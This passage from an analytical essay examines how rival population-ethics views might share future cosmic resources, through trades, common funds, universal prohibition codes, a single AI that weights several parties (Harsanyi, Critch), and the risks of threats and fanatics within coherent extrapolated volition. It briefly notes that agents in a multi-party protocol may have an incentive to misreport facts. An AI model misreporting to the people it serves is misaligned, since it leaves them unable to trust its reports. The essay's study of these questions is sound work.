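The remaining option is to compel people to contribute. Forethought was initially optimistic about voluntary contracts but now thinks the best approach is for governments to tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. Social pressure can also raise money, but probably only in communities of hundreds or thousands. The drawback of taxation is that minorities pay for things they do not value, while their own causes may get nothing.

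Whether pooling raises spending on shared goods also depends on people's preferences. Some people give a fixed fraction of their income to moral causes, whatever it achieves, so even a ten-billion-fold discount would not change how much they give. Forethought thinks this describes much present behaviour, since people rarely give much more when they learn that charities are far more effective than they had thought.

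If returns diminish, distributing resources widely can reduce spending on a shared good unless people coordinate. Suppose each person's utility is √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is that person's private spending and *g* is everyone's spending on the shared good. A single ruler who held all the resources would spend about 1 per cent of them on the shared good. A hundred people with equal shares would together spend 0.01 per cent if they acted alone and 50 per cent if they coordinated. The ruler spends more than the uncoordinated hundred because her private wants are closer to being satisfied.

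A single ruler sometimes devotes more to a shared good than many people would, even if they coordinated. If each person wants only one galaxy for private use, a ruler with 10,000 galaxies can devote 9,999 to the shared good. A thousand people who split those galaxies equally would devote only 9,000 if each cared so little about the shared good that she would keep one galaxy for herself first, even with pooling. In the cases Forethought examined, pooling never reduced the resources devoted to shared goods, but wide distribution sometimes did.

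Pooling also adds nothing if people's values are identical or have nothing in common. It matters most to people for whom population ethics is one concern among several, since a single-minded totalist already spends everything on happy lives.

### Which moral goals suit a common fund

Preventing extreme suffering is a good candidate for joint funding because such suffering is bad on nearly every population view. The main exceptions are person-affecting views without the asymmetry, on which misery among people who do not yet exist may not matter.

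The cost of ending suffering may also be limited. The 50 buyers needed only 2.9 of the 100 units in their world to end all the suffering in it. A fund could pay for suffering-free designs and for research into which minds suffer, and taxes could fall once little suffering was left. But the cost could be far higher if the only effective designs were much less efficient, or if some owners refused every offer.

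Creating happy lives has no such natural limit and much narrower support. In the invented society of 1,000 people, 850 hold a person-affecting view, 100 are totalists and 50 are suffering-focused. Each person has an equal share, which is worth 1 to them if spent on their private plans, or 0.02 to every supporter of a moral goal if spent on that goal. If only the totalists put their shares into a fund for happy lives, the fund would be worth 2 to each of them. If a tax put everyone's share into the fund, it would be worth 20 to each totalist and nothing to the 850, who would lose their private plans. Suffering-focused people might see the fund as a risk or a harm.

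If everyone had one vote, the totalists would lose by 900 to 100. If votes were weighted by power, they would have 60 per cent and could impose the tax. The suffering-focused minority depends more on others. A fund of their own would be worth 1 to each of them, no better than their private plans, but a suffering-prevention fund that included everyone would be worth 20 to each of them, as long as enough suffering remained to prevent.

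One compromise would be to make everyone pay but let each person choose a cause. Totalists could then fund happy settlements without using money from people who object to them. But many people might choose causes that benefit their own group. Forethought considers a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a billion of whom share her loyalty. She values a unit spent on her nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on the universal good at 0.0001. Coordinating with her fellow nationalists gives her a multiplier of 10 million, compared with 1 million for coordinating with everyone.

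People might also pool resources for something others consider worthless or bad. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and large nature preserves in space. It assigns the preserves zero value, and so ranks them below private consumption. A negative utilitarian would rank an empty preserve above any private project that risked creating suffering. People who value untouched nature could therefore join those who want to prevent new suffering in funding empty galaxies, and totalists could be taxed to help pay for them.

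### Prohibitions in every share

A ban can achieve some of the same aims without a fund. The AI Futures Project's Space Governance Plan would ban torture and slavery in every settlement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a short universal code that requires settlers to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. The paper leaves open whether the AI systems that enforce the code should also collect taxes for moral public goods.

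Suffering-focused parties have the most to gain from the code. If it required suffering-free minds, the totalists in the earlier trade would lose about 6 per cent of their welfare without compensation, and the negative utilitarians would keep all their resources. Totalists could reasonably ask for a larger initial share in return for accepting the rule. If the code were a final settlement, suffering-focused parties would in turn have to tolerate whatever it did not forbid, including expansion they consider dangerous.

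A ban on torture alone would do much less. Torture ordinarily means inflicting severe pain deliberately, whereas much of the suffering that these parties fear is a by-product. Nobody tortures the settlers with an incurable disease or the minds in the trading example. Totalists would give up almost nothing under such a ban, and it would prevent none of this suffering. It would mainly constrain people who value cruelty or harsh punishment.

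A ban on slavery raises a different difficulty, because people could design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy their servitude, as Forethought points out. A totalist who cares only about how good lives feel would count billions of these servants as a gain. Someone who thinks servitude is wrong even when the servant enjoys it would want the ban to cover them. People with person-affecting views might be torn, since the ban could deprive existing people of cheap labour.

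### Defining negative experience

The Space Governance Plan acknowledges that even an advanced superintelligence might need some reflection to work out exactly what such bans should cover. One of its open questions is what negative experiences are. Obvious tests can misjudge unfamiliar minds. Testing whether a mind tries to avoid an experience may count simple programs that feel nothing as suffering, while testing whether it complains can miss suffering in minds whose designers have removed the complaints. Forethought notes that even among humans, many people value things that others find unpleasant, such as intense exercise and sad films.

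The plan also raises a possible exception for experiences that are necessary for a strongly positive life. This would protect mountaineers and athletes, but totalists could also use it to defend minds that produce 10 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, if their efficiency depends on the suffering. Without the exception, the code might forbid almost any human-like life. The totalists and the suffering-focused party would therefore resume their dispute, this time over how to word a rule they had both accepted.

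If people leave the definition to a superintelligence, they could arguably also ask it to settle the rest of ethics before they agree on any code. One of the plan's writers largely accepts this, and says the scenario describes particular rules to be concrete. He also concedes that making AI systems this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. An AI could be excellent at engineering and still be wrong about which minds suffer, and a mistake in a universal code would affect every share.

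People could revise the code as they learned more. Under the nightwatchman proposal, they could vote to add a prohibition that would apply in every star system. Forethought warns that a code could block moral progress if it is too broad or too hard to change, but that people could evade its purpose if it is too narrow or rewrite it for bad ends if it is too easy to change. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that humanity-wide agreements, such as a ban on a powerful weapon, could be far harder to reach if people wait until separate groups have settled beyond Earth.

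### When a majority bans what a minority values most

The power to add prohibitions could also undo the division. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. It compares this to how most rich countries criminalise the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, although the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society and a minority of people value them highly.

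In the society of 1,000, the 850 people with person-affecting views might find galaxies full of blissful digital minds distasteful and vote to forbid them. They would lose almost nothing, since they had no use for those galaxies, but the totalists would lose most of what made their share valuable. The drug comparison understates the danger, because people whom a ban prevents from existing cannot campaign against it as drug users can. A code for all settlements might also be much harder to repeal.

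The totalist minority might be able to buy permission. If each of the 850 would drop the objection for a hundredth of a share, the totalists could compensate them all with 8.5 of their 100 shares. But permission would benefit every totalist, so each would prefer that the others give up their shares. A majority that discovered it could sell permission would also have a reason to propose more bans. Requiring the majority to compensate the people it restricts would remove that incentive and discourage bans that their supporters hardly care about. But it would also force a suffering-focused party to compensate people for being forbidden to do what it sees as atrocities.

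Another safeguard is to require near-unanimity. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the 100 totalists could block a ban on blissful minds, but also a ban on their most efficient minds, however much those minds suffered. The 50 suffering-focused people could not block anything alone. Near-unanimity favours whatever the code already permits, so it matters a lot whether settlers start out free to create any minds they like or need permission first.

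The code could instead allow new bans only to protect beings who would live badly without them. Distaste for another society would not be enough. Totalists could then fill their galaxies with happy minds, and suffering-focused parties could seek bans on minds that suffer. The rule would not help people who value untouched nature for its own sake. People who want galaxies kept empty because any new population might one day suffer would have to argue that this risk alone justified a ban.

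## One AI acting for all parties instead of separate shares

Separate owners need trades, common funds and codes because each controls only part of the resources. The parties could instead give everything to a single AI that follows one policy on behalf of them all. In a passage on LessWrong's *values handshakes* page, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a version of this for superintelligent AIs that might otherwise go to war. They could sign a treaty that gives each of them half the universe, but Alexander thinks that if they trusted each other, they would prefer to merge into one AI that held both sets of values in proportion to their strength.

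A single AI acting for all parties would avoid free-riding. In the earlier example, a million galaxy owners each prefer copies of themselves to a shared good. An AI that gave every owner equal weight would count the shared good's benefit to all of them, so it would produce that good everywhere, without contracts or taxes. Conflicts between population views are harder to resolve, because the result depends on how the AI combines the parties' values.

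### Harsanyi's theorem

A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that leaves an AI seeking efficiency little choice about how to combine the parties' values. Suppose each party scores outcomes and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average score, and all parties agree on the probabilities. If the AI ranks gambles the same way and prefers whatever all the parties prefer, its own score for an outcome must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that researchers often cite this theorem to justify adding up people's preferences, but argues that even those who accept it as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

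The theorem does not determine how much weight each party gets. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also efficient, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

Weighted sums produce extreme results when values are linear. Suppose two parties want the same galaxies for different purposes and neither cares what the other does. If the first party has weight *w* and gets a fraction *s* of the galaxies, the AI maximises

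*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*).

With *w* at 0.51, each galaxy adds 0.51 to the sum if it goes to the first party and 0.49 if it goes to the second, so the AI gives them all to the first party. The AI would accept a split only if *w* were exactly 0.5, and it would then be indifferent between all possible splits, including those that leave one party with nothing. All these divisions are efficient, so a preference for an equal split has to come from a separate fairness rule, such as equal shares or the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies gains instead of adding scores. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that an agent with a single coherent ranking of gambles would not choose the Nash solution.

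The result is less extreme if each extra resource is worth less to a party than the one before. If both parties value a share *s* at √*s*, a weight of 0.6 gives the first party about 69 per cent of the galaxies. Critch suggests adding a slight curve of this kind to linear utilities, so that each pair of weights leads to only one division. Someone would still have to decide which division to aim for. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that an AI system that keeps a list of efficient options instead of ranking them all must use hidden weights, use an arbitrary tie-break or ask a human when it has to act.

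### The trade example under one policy

In the earlier trade between totalists and a suffering-focused party, the usual minds produced 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering per unit of resources, and suffering-free minds produced 8.5 units of happiness. Suppose one AI now controls all 100 units of resources, and the suffering-focused party counts each unit of suffering 20 times. If only the usual minds are possible, using one unit of resources to create them adds 9 to the totalists' score and subtracts 20 from the other party's. If the AI gives these scores weights of *w* and 1 − *w*, it gains from creating the minds when 9*w* is greater than 20 × (1 − *w*). It therefore uses all the resources if *w* is above 20/29, or about 0.69, and none if *w* is below that.

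| Totalists' weight | Only the usual minds are possible | Suffering-free minds are possible too |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | Everything left empty | Suffering-free minds everywhere |
| 0.69 to 0.976 | Usual minds everywhere | Suffering-free minds everywhere |
| Above 0.976 | Usual minds everywhere | Usual minds everywhere |

If only the usual minds are possible, a merger could leave the stronger party much worse off. Totalists with 60 per cent of the power would get nothing from an AI that gave them a weight of 0.6, whereas a 60 per cent share of the resources would give them 540 units of welfare. If the totalists' weight were 0.7, the suffering-focused party would regret merging, because there would be 100 units of suffering, compared with 70 if it had kept its 30 per cent of the resources empty.

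Creating minds that don't suffer removes most of the conflict. For nearly all weights, the AI creates them everywhere, which yields 850 units of welfare and no suffering. The outcome is the same as in the trade where the suffering-focused party gives up all 50 of its units, but the AI reaches it without bargaining, and neither party has to trust the other to keep a promise.

Even an efficient joint policy can leave a party worse off than separate shares would. If suffering-free minds produced only 4 units of happiness per unit of resources, an AI that weighted the parties equally would still use all the resources to make them. Total welfare would be 400, but the totalists could get 450 by keeping their half and using it to make the usual minds, so they should refuse to merge on these terms. Critch lists this among the problems his theory leaves open.

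One remedy is for the AI to look for improvements on separate shares and reject any policy that would leave either party worse off than its own share would. It could then adopt the trade described earlier for minds of this efficiency, with suffering-free minds on 90 units and the usual minds on the other 10. Maximizing a weighted sum would never single out this mixture, because at a totalist weight of 0.8 the AI is indifferent between the two kinds of minds, and at any other weight it uses only one of them.

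### Putting utilities on a common scale

A weighted sum, like an average of the parties' views, needs an exchange rate between their units. The 0.69 figure comes from counting each unit of suffering 20 times. The switch would come at a totalist weight of 0.1 if each unit counted once, and at 0.96 if it counted 200 times.

A common solution is to rescale each party's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. If only the usual minds are available, the switch then comes at a weight of 0.5, whatever multiple the suffering-focused party uses. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from different sets of axioms. The first considers only the available options, and the second considers every option that could conceivably arise.

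They motivate the second version with a story about five kindergarten children. Four slightly prefer an option that gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth would die under that option. If only these two options were considered, stretching the scores would treat an extra toy and a life as equally important. Including options in which the other children die shows that the toy matters very little.

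For population ethics, the same change can decide whether anyone settles the galaxies. Suppose someone could conceivably use the 100 units to create 10,000 units of suffering and no happiness, though no party wants this. The difference between empty space and the usual minds then covers about 8 per cent of the totalists' range and only 1 per cent of the suffering-focused party's. The totalist weight at which the AI switches from leaving space empty to filling it therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. An AI that gave totalists a weight of 0.3 would leave everything empty without this option in the range and fill everything with it included.

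Both versions have other problems. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that the first makes the ranking of two options depend on what else is available, and that the set of all possible options is hard to define. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that rescaling separately for each decision can produce cycles, in which an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to set the scale once for all the decisions an agent might face. To give each theory an equal say, they tentatively recommend equalising the variance of each theory's scores, a measure of their spread, instead of the distance between best and worst.

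Another approach is to compare the parties' views using something they value in the same way. Totalists and presentists agree that it is good to improve the life of someone alive today, so the AI could count one unit of that person's welfare equally for both. Greaves and Ord apply this scale to space settlement. They discuss a single person torn between these views, but say their approach could also apply to groups. They assume 100,000 colonies that last 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. They also assume that, to launch the colonies, people alive today would accept a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century. On the common scale, the total view then favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as the presentist view opposes it. The AI would therefore choose settlement even if totalists had a weight of just over one in 100 million,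 and the presentists would bear the loss. If resources were divided instead, the totalist minority could settle only what its own share allowed.

The same method can also produce a policy that matches nobody's view. Greaves and Ord show that several critical-level views combine into one, with a critical level equal to their weighted average. If half the weight goes to totalists, whose critical level is zero, and half to people with a critical level of 20, the AI will act as though the level were 10. It will leave every galaxy empty if the settlers would have a welfare level of 5, and fill every galaxy if they would have a level of 15. With separate shares, the totalists would settle their half in both cases, and the others would leave theirs empty.

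Parties also have a reason to misstate their values. Stuart Armstrong writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no efficient way of setting the scale is immune to lying unless it makes one party a dictator. Suppose the totalists have a weight of 0.6, both kinds of minds are available and the AI scores each party's options from 0 to 1. If the totalists are honest, the AI makes suffering-free minds and they get 850. If they pretend to value these minds at only 2 per unit of resources instead of 8.5, the AI makes the usual minds and they get 900. Parties with separate shares can bluff when they trade, but they cannot take away what the other side already holds by lying.

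### When the parties disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires the parties to agree on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that this assumption is only implicit and that the theorem fails without it. People with rival views on population ethics may well disagree about facts too, such as which digital minds can suffer.

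Critch worked out what an efficient policy looks like in that case, and presented the result again with Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). The AI must do two things:

- When it estimates how well an action serves a party, it uses that party's own beliefs.
- As evidence comes in, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to that evidence. Weight therefore moves towards whoever predicts better.

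Suppose a totalist party and a suffering-focused party start with equal weights of 0.5, and a test will soon show whether small digital minds suffer. The suffering-focused party thinks the test has a 0.8 probability of showing suffering, and the totalists think the probability is 0.2. If the test shows suffering, the AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to this result. The suffering-focused party then has 0.4 and the totalists have 0.1, which the AI rescales to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1. If the test shows no suffering, the totalists' weight becomes 0.8 instead.

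Now suppose the parties also disagree about 100 galaxies, which the totalists want to fill with large minds and the others want to leave empty. The test has no bearing on this dispute, and each party assigns a value of 1 to every galaxy used as it wants. An even split would give each party 50. Under Critch's rule, the AI leaves all 100 galaxies empty if the test shows suffering and fills them all if it does not. Each party thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of getting all 100, so each expects 80 and prefers this policy to the split. In effect, they have bet on the test result. Critch proves that the AI's policy is not efficient as long as the AI could still settle some bet that both parties would want to make.

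Critch and Russell use a similar example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each therefore expects a value of 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever is right, compared with 20 if they share it equally. Under any robot with fixed weights, at least one of them would expect less than 27.

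The shift in weights can also matter when the test bears directly on the decision. Suppose the usual minds are the only ones possible, and they are small digital minds that may or may not suffer. If the totalists' weight were fixed at 0.8, the AI would fill everything even if the test showed suffering, since 0.8 is above the 0.69 needed. Under Critch's rule, a test that showed suffering would reduce their weight to 0.5, and the AI would leave everything empty. A test that showed no suffering would raise their weight to 0.94, but they would gain nothing, because nobody would then object to filling everything. Totalists who foresaw this would ask for a starting weight of at least 0.9.

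Under this rule, a test result showing that small minds suffer gives more weight to a suffering-focused view, although it isn't evidence about how much suffering matters compared with happiness. Critch says one can think of the AI as uncertain about a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and whose values are correct. He finds this reading somewhat unnatural because it mixes what is with what ought to be, but he suggests that people who reason this way may feel that they are discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world. A moral realist might object that the galaxies should go to whoever is right about ethics, even if that person is a poor forecaster.

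### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

The two parties in the galaxy example expect 80 galaxies each, but there are only 100. Economists call it *spurious unanimity* when people agree only because their beliefs conflict in this way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates it with two groups of voters who disagree about an amendment. Both support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, but only because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side, and at least one of them must be wrong.

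With linear values, the bet does no harm on average, since an outsider who thought both test results equally likely would expect each party to get 50 galaxies. But it can be wasteful for parties that are more easily satisfied. Sharing the cake gives Alice and Bob a combined 40, whereas the bet gives them 30 whatever the cake's colour. The same outsider would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet, less than the 20 each would get from sharing.

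One could therefore require the AI to follow unanimous preferences only when the parties' beliefs agree. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) examines such a rule, which averages the parties' beliefs and adds up their rescaled utilities. In the case where the usual minds may or may not suffer, suppose the AI has to decide before the test and suffering still counts 20 times. It would fill everything once the totalists' weight exceeded about 0.62 if it used each party's own beliefs, or about 0.51 if it used the average probability of 0.5. Averaging is flawed when parties hold different private information, because each may be indifferent between two bets even though their combined information would reveal which one wins.

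There may be no fully satisfactory rule. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) studies a planner who always follows unanimous preferences and judges every party's interests by a single set of beliefs. Even when the parties' beliefs are vague, the planner has to ignore somebody unless everyone considers one set of probabilities to be among the most plausible. A slight disagreement is enough to cause the problem. Critch's AI avoids it by judging each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and so has to settle bets between them.

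### Regret after the bet

Before the test, both parties had good reason to accept the policy. Afterwards, the loser knows it will get none of the 100 galaxies and would rather have insisted on an even split. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to uphold them once the bets are settled.

Desai, Critch and Russell simulated a simple case of this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. An AI moved around a grid that contained one goal for each of two principals. The first principal believed every move would work as intended, while the second believed one in five would go astray. In a world where moves always worked, the AI set off towards the second principal's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards the first's. The researchers estimated the second principal's expected reward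 at each step by running 100 simulations based on that principal's beliefs. The estimate stayed high until the AI turned, then fell sharply.

In a simulated world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. Desai and colleagues warn that parties in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Both principals were computer models that could not quit, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not how people would respond.

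The parties could limit the damage by betting only part of what they have. In the galaxy example, each could keep 20 galaxies whatever happened, and the winner of the test would take the other 60. Each would then expect 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 galaxies, which is less than the 80 they would expect from betting everything but more than an even split would give them. They could also compare evidence before betting. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the suffering-focused party had run experiments that the totalists had not seen, the totalists might do better to give up some weight in return for the results than to bet against that party.

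### Recent work on AI systems with several principals

Critch hopes that better joint policies will make sharing an AI more attractive than racing to build rival ones. Some researchers have recently sought joint policies for groups with conflicting values. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), some methods combine the groups' preferences by adding up welfare or applying a bargaining rule, including a cautious version of Nash's. Others model the process as a game between the groups, which lets researchers study how people might manipulate the result.

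*MPAC* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that work for different people or organisations, starts from an arrangement closer to separate shares. Each party has at least one agent of its own, and some agents may have an incentive to misreport the facts. Disagreements between agents can end in deadlock because no person or system has authority over all of them. A joint AI would avoid such deadlocks, but the parties would first have to agree on how to weight their views, what scale to compare them on, and whose beliefs the AI should use.

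An AI could also try to work out what the parties would agree to if they bargained. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, list the possible actions and simulate a negotiation under ideal conditions, with all the stakeholders present even if that is impossible in reality. This is reasonable for a dispute among a known group of people, but in a negotiation over an empty galaxy, totalists might want to include the trillion people who could live there, while presentists would include only people alive today. The parties would have to resolve part of their disagreement about population ethics before the AI could list the stakeholders.

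## Threats and the outcome if no agreement is reached

The terms of an agreement depend on what would happen without one, whether the parties bargain for themselves or an AI works out what they would agree to. A party can therefore get better terms by making that outcome worse for someone else.

### Offers and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought illustrate the danger of threats with Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. If Alice offers Bob a trade and he declines, he is no worse off for having met her. But she could instead threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value at all. This is a threat rather than an offer because Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he complies or refuses.

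By this standard, even people who threaten nobody can look like extortionists. In the earlier trade, the totalists' minds produced 50 units of suffering, and the negative utilitarians gave up as many as 40 units of resources to end it. The negative utilitarians would also have been better off if the totalists had never existed. But the totalists would have created those minds even if nobody could give them resources to stop. Alice plans to harm the animals only for leverage, and would have left them alone if the plan gained her nothing.

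Parties that care about what happens outside their own shares are the most exposed to threats. Presentists need to worry only about harm to people alive today. Suppose one unit of resources can produce 10 units of suffering. For a totalist who gets 9 units of welfare from each unit of resources, this is about as bad as losing 1.1 units of resources. For a suffering-focused party that spends its resources on research, with each unit preventing 2 units of suffering, the same harm is as bad as losing 5 units of resources. Guarding its own share won't help, because suffering matters to it equally wherever it happens.

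Suppose the suffering-focused party and a neighbour each have 50 units of resources. The neighbour wants only to build monuments and does not care about suffering. Without a threat, the neighbour would cause no suffering, and the two would have nothing to trade. But suppose the neighbour will spend *c* units on creating suffering if there is no deal. If the suffering-focused party pays *T* units to prevent this, it gains 10*c* − 2*T* compared with no deal, and the neighbour gains *T* + *c*. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

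| Units the neighbour would spend on harm | Suffering in the fallback | Payment under the Nash solution | Units the suffering-focused party keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 25 | 250 | 50 | 0 |

A neighbour prepared to spend half its share on harm would get everything the other party owns. Each payment is a Pareto improvement on the fallback, and nobody suffers, but the research ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people who hold the correct moral view could likewise lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carries out a threat, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

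### If some threats are carried out

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask what happens if carrying out threats uses up a small but meaningful fraction of future resources. For each kind of moral view, they consider whether trade would still lead to a "mostly great" future, one that achieves most of the possible value.

| If the correct view has | A mostly great future through trade is |
|---|---|
| A limit on good, joint aggregation, and bads that do not weigh very heavily | Likely |
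| A limit on good, joint aggregation, and bads that weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| A limit on good and separate aggregation | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing |
| No limit on good, and bads that do not weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other parties' projects happen to serve this view too |
| No limit on good, and bads that weigh heavily | Unlikely |

How much carried-out threats reduce the value of the future depends on the weight given to suffering. In an invented example, humanity has 100,000 units of resources and uses 99 per cent of them for suffering-free minds, producing 8.5 units of happiness per unit of resources. Carried-out threats use the other 1 per cent, producing 10 units of suffering per unit. The totals are 841,500 units of happiness and 10,000 of suffering. A totalist who weighs happiness and suffering equally would consider this world 98 per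 cent as good as one without threats. Someone who gives suffering 20 times as much weight as happiness would put it at about 75 per cent, and someone who gives it 100 times as much would prefer an empty universe.

The bounded views described earlier, which value *x* units of good at *x* ÷ (*x* + 500), differ even more. With joint aggregation, the world scores 0.999 out of 1. With separate aggregation, it scores 0.999 for its happiness minus 0.952 for its suffering, or about 0.05, so one per cent of resources has destroyed 95 per cent of the value.

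Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nobody carried out threats, trade would fall short only for views that are linear in resources, because hybrid goods that suit two such views are probably rare.

They say they have not looked into threats in much depth, and that little public writing exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. They assume that threats use up a meaningful fraction of resources, but do not estimate how likely this is. Still, because most of the views they consider are vulnerable to threats, they recommend trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice. In his summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that without prevention the future could lose much of its value or end up worse than nothing.

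### People who sincerely want others harmed

Alice would rather have Bob's resources than hurt animals, but Thomas Cederborg is worried about people who want others to suffer for its own sake. He mainly criticizes a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should eventually do. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains, the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that they would then agree.

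In one version, delegates in a kind of parliament represent people who still disagree. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, though no lottery takes place. Without this pretence, a narrow majority could do anything it liked to everyone else. But the pretence makes a random dictator the fallback if negotiations fail, because each delegate bargains as if the person they represent had a small chance of deciding everything.

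*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg's original post, describes a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment, and who would inflict it if they could. The other delegates have to act as if a fanatic might win the lottery, so they accept a lesser punishment for certain to avoid a small chance of the worst one. Even the lesser punishment could be horrific, since a superintelligence could always think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ new minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

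Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people would create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If everyone else would create Heaven, choosing a dictator at random has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for an ordinary person. An empty future has a value of 0, which is higher, so ordinary people would let the 1 per cent take everything in return for not creating Hell. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a fallback.

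The fanatics' power depends on how bad Hell would be compared with how good Heaven would be. If only one person in a million were a fanatic, Hell would have to be about a million times as bad as Heaven is good for the threat of Hell to outweigh the prospect of Heaven. Cederborg thinks a superintelligence could create a Hell that bad. Strict negative utilitarians see no positive value in Heaven, so for them the threat of Hell outweighs it even if there is only one fanatic.

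Other proposals also use a random dictator as the fallback. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, by the AI researcher known as Davidad, suggests looking for a Nash bargain with that fallback. Cederborg raised the same objection to it in a comment.

One intended advantage of the parliament is that it responds to strong preferences. Arbital argues that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them. Suffering-focused minorities would benefit from this. But an AI that weighs preferences by strength of feeling alone will also give weight to the preferences of fanatics.

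David Althaus doubts that all fanatics would change their minds if they knew more and thought for longer. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil, and some malevolent people may endorse their own malevolence on reflection. Cederborg's argument requires only a few such people among billions.

He later made the broader claim, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), that any AI that does what a group wants would be extremely bad for individuals, because a group and a person are different types of thing. He compares this to an AI that serves a man named Gregg and destroys all of Gregg's cells because Gregg wants to be uploaded to a computer. The comparison shows that serving a group need not be good for its members, but not that it would usually be terrible for them. His narrower argument about the random dictator is stronger because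 it explains exactly how the harm would occur. One commenter made the more modest general point that combining many people's values requires resolving their disagreements, and that whoever chooses the method must rely on their own values.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, worries about ordinary people as well as fanatics. His list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, summarises an argument he calls "Morality is scary". He argues that human morality often comes from status games that amplify random parts of what people value, sometimes with frightening results. An AI that faithfully carried out the winning morality could therefore do terrible things even if no extremist were involved.

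One reply to Dai was that a reasonable compromise would at least give everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as its owner wished, and would bar anyone from simulating an existing person without that person's consent. Dai asked why the bargaining would preserve this protection if a large bloc wanted to punish someone and only a few people objected. He also worried that people would fill their utopias with simulated enemies to punish or low-status people to lord over. His critic conceded that owners could create new people to lord over, but still thought the result far better than a universe of paperclips. Someone with a presentist view might agree, but a suffering-focused party would see a serious flaw, since the new people left unprotected could vastly outnumber those alive today.

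### A fallback that ignores threats

One remedy for leverage is to define the fallback as what each party would do with its own share if bargaining were impossible. The monument-builder would then build monuments, and the Nash payment would be zero whatever it threatened. An AI that calculated the bargain on everyone's behalf could apply this rule directly, but it would have to know what each party really wants, and an extortionist would have a reason to pretend to enjoy cruelty.

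People who really enjoy cruelty would still be a problem. Suppose the fanatics in Yudkowsky's example get 1 per cent of the resources instead of a 1 per cent chance of everything, and fill their share with people to punish. If the harm is proportional to the resources used, the world is still worth −0.01 to someone who cares equally about everyone everywhere. But separate shares protect the interests of someone who cares only about people alive today, as long as those alive today can stay safely outside the fanatics' share.

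The discussion of Dai's argument also produced a proposal for bargaining in two rounds. In the first, the AI treats each person as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly what that person would like them to be, so nobody can gain by demanding that others suffer. The outcome becomes the fallback for the second round, in which people bargain with their real preferences.

This removes malice from the fallback, but also compassion. In the first round, the AI would treat a suffering-focused person as if nobody else were suffering, so she would have no reason to ask for limits on what others do. The fallback could contain a great deal of misery, which she would have to make concessions to prevent in the second round. The procedure also gives a say only to people alive when the AI starts, so their successors and creations depend on how much those people care about them.

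### Rights that bargaining cannot touch

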